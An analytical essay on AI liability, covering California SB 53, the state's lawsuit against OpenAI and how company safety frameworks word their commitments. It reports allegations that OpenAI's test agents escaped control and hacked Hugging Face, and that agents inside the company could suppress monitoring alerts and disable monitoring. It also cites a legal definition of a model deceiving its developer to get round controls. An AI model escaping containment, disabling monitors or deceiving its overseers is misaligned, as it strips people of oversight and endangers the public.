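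The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is the closest it comes to relying on a safety framework. The main case is about the gap between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The complaint says OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state could still use a framework as evidence, or argue that a breach of SB 53 made a business practice "unlawful", but its case doesn't depend on either.

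California has plausible reasons to sue under a law other than SB 53. SB 53 offers a penalty for a breach, while California wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI works. The state also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. SB 53 is also an awkward fit for the attack. Its definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and nobody seems to have been hurt. Another part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether the attack meets those conditions.

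The nuisance claim also helps the state because it doesn't depend on any promise, so California could have made it even if OpenAI had published no framework. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

OpenAI rejects the accusations, and no court has ruled on them. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the state and said it had found no other incident as severe. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

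California's attempt to get records from OpenAI before suing it bears on how much a legal right to records is worth. The state opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). According to the state, OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

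If that is accurate, the state had obtained less by subpoena than METR's investigators did by invitation in the summer, when they had more material than they could read in six days. A company that doesn't want to cooperate can make officials fight for each category of document. But a court can order OpenAI to comply, whereas a company can withdraw an invitation at any time. Stanford's Daniel Ho told Myrow that disclosure during the case might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the parties not settling before trial, and a settlement could leave the public with very little.

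Another drawback of depending on one state official is that the state benefits financially from AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. This didn't stop Bonta from suing, but a future attorney general might give it more weight.

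Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other private groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders against all five. Private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property through the unfair practice, which may be a serious obstacle for campaign groups. But the Unfair Competition Law does give them a way to try, unlike SB 53.

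### Does liability lead companies to promise less?

SB 53 fixes the subjects a framework must cover but lets the company decide how much to promise on most of them. A company can't breach a statement that it "may" do something, so a lawyer trying to reduce the risk of penalties will prefer "may" to "will". If every company takes that advice, the frameworks will be legally enforceable but contain hardly any binding commitments.

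OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", gives this argument some support, most clearly in cybersecurity. Its top level, Tier 3, is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the governance document lacks the Preparedness Framework's duty to halt development until safeguards meet a Critical standard. It says a model may be approved for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, and that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose risk is too high.

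So if California tried to penalise OpenAI for continuing to develop Astra in August, OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt isn't in the document that SB 53 requires it to follow. The state could point out that OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment, and a court might treat the two as one. Still, OpenAI's position is stronger than if it had put the duty in the governance document.

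But in other parts of that document, where the law specified the content, OpenAI accepted a wider commitment than it had chosen for itself. The document covers harmful manipulation, as well as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which is far below the Preparedness Framework's bar for severe harm. Its definition of loss of control includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, wording that comes almost directly from SB 53.

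The dates also weaken the argument. OpenAI removed its promise of independent audits in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53 and three months before the EU published its code. Lawyers may have expected legislation, since the AI Act was already law and drafts of the code were circulating. But competition, cost and a shortage of auditors can explain the change without SB 53.

Anthropic's case is harder to interpret. It calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it will address legal requirements that exceed or differ from the policy in separate documents. It published one of these, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic says it separates them to keep the policy focused on its most important measures instead of expanding it "to address every obligation we face". It also uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary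 sense, for things like existential threats, rather than in a statutory one.

That explanation is plausible, because a policy about the survival of civilisation would become hard to read if it also had to cover every incident that might kill more than 50 people. The split also has a legal advantage, whether or not Anthropic intended it, because the duty to comply applies most naturally to the compliance framework. Anthropic therefore probably didn't loosen its policy in February 2026 out of fear of that duty. In April, with SB 53 in force, Anthropic strengthened the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand external reviews. A company might feel free to make such a promise because it isn't in the legally required document, but Anthropic might also have made the same change without SB 53.

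Separating the documents protects the company less than it seems to, because the rule against misleading statements applies to both. If Anthropic falsely told the public that it had obtained a review its policy required, it couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the policy was voluntary. It would be safe only if it was open about breaking the promise. That openness would still help outsiders, who can criticise an admitted breach far more easily than a hidden one.

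Liability may have a stronger effect on how candid companies are about danger. The private complaint quotes Sam Altman's old warnings about the end of the world and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" as evidence that the companies know what they are risking. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that in California's suit, Bonta similarly cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A lawyer who reads that may advise against publishing another such report or inviting an evaluator who might write one.

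But silence is risky too, since California also accuses OpenAI of hiding the extent of the problem. Pusateri, replying to the Associated Press, listed the independent reports that OpenAI had published among the steps it had taken. A company that expects to be sued has a reason to want evidence that outsiders examined its safeguards and that it fixed the problems they found. Whether this reason outweighs the fear of a damaging report probably depends on what the company expects the outsiders to find, which is a poor basis for deciding when to bring them in.

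Companies have other reasons for cautious wording that have little to do with AI law. OpenAI wrote one document for both California and Europe, and text that has to satisfy two sets of rules tends to become general. Shareholders can also sue over misleading statements, and the sums can be much larger than $1 million. The private complaint cites a registration statement that Anthropic amended on 10 November as part of its plan to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position would have its lawyers read every promise even if SB 53 didn't exist.

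OpenAI's planned revision of the Preparedness Framework should help distinguish between these explanations. If the company drops the duty to halt, competition would be the more likely reason, because SB 53 probably didn't enforce that duty. If it keeps the duty in the framework but never moves it into the governance document, fear of liability would look more important.

Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by setting the minimum themselves, because a company could then no longer reduce its legal risk by promising less outside testing than the law requires. OpenAI's "may solicit" wording doesn't release it from the European code it signed, which says signatories will ensure outside evaluation unless an exception applies. A state could likewise require every large developer to give a qualified evaluator a stated number of days with each major model, and let the evaluator choose the tests.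 Companies would lose some flexibility, and a badly chosen minimum could send scarce evaluators to the wrong models.
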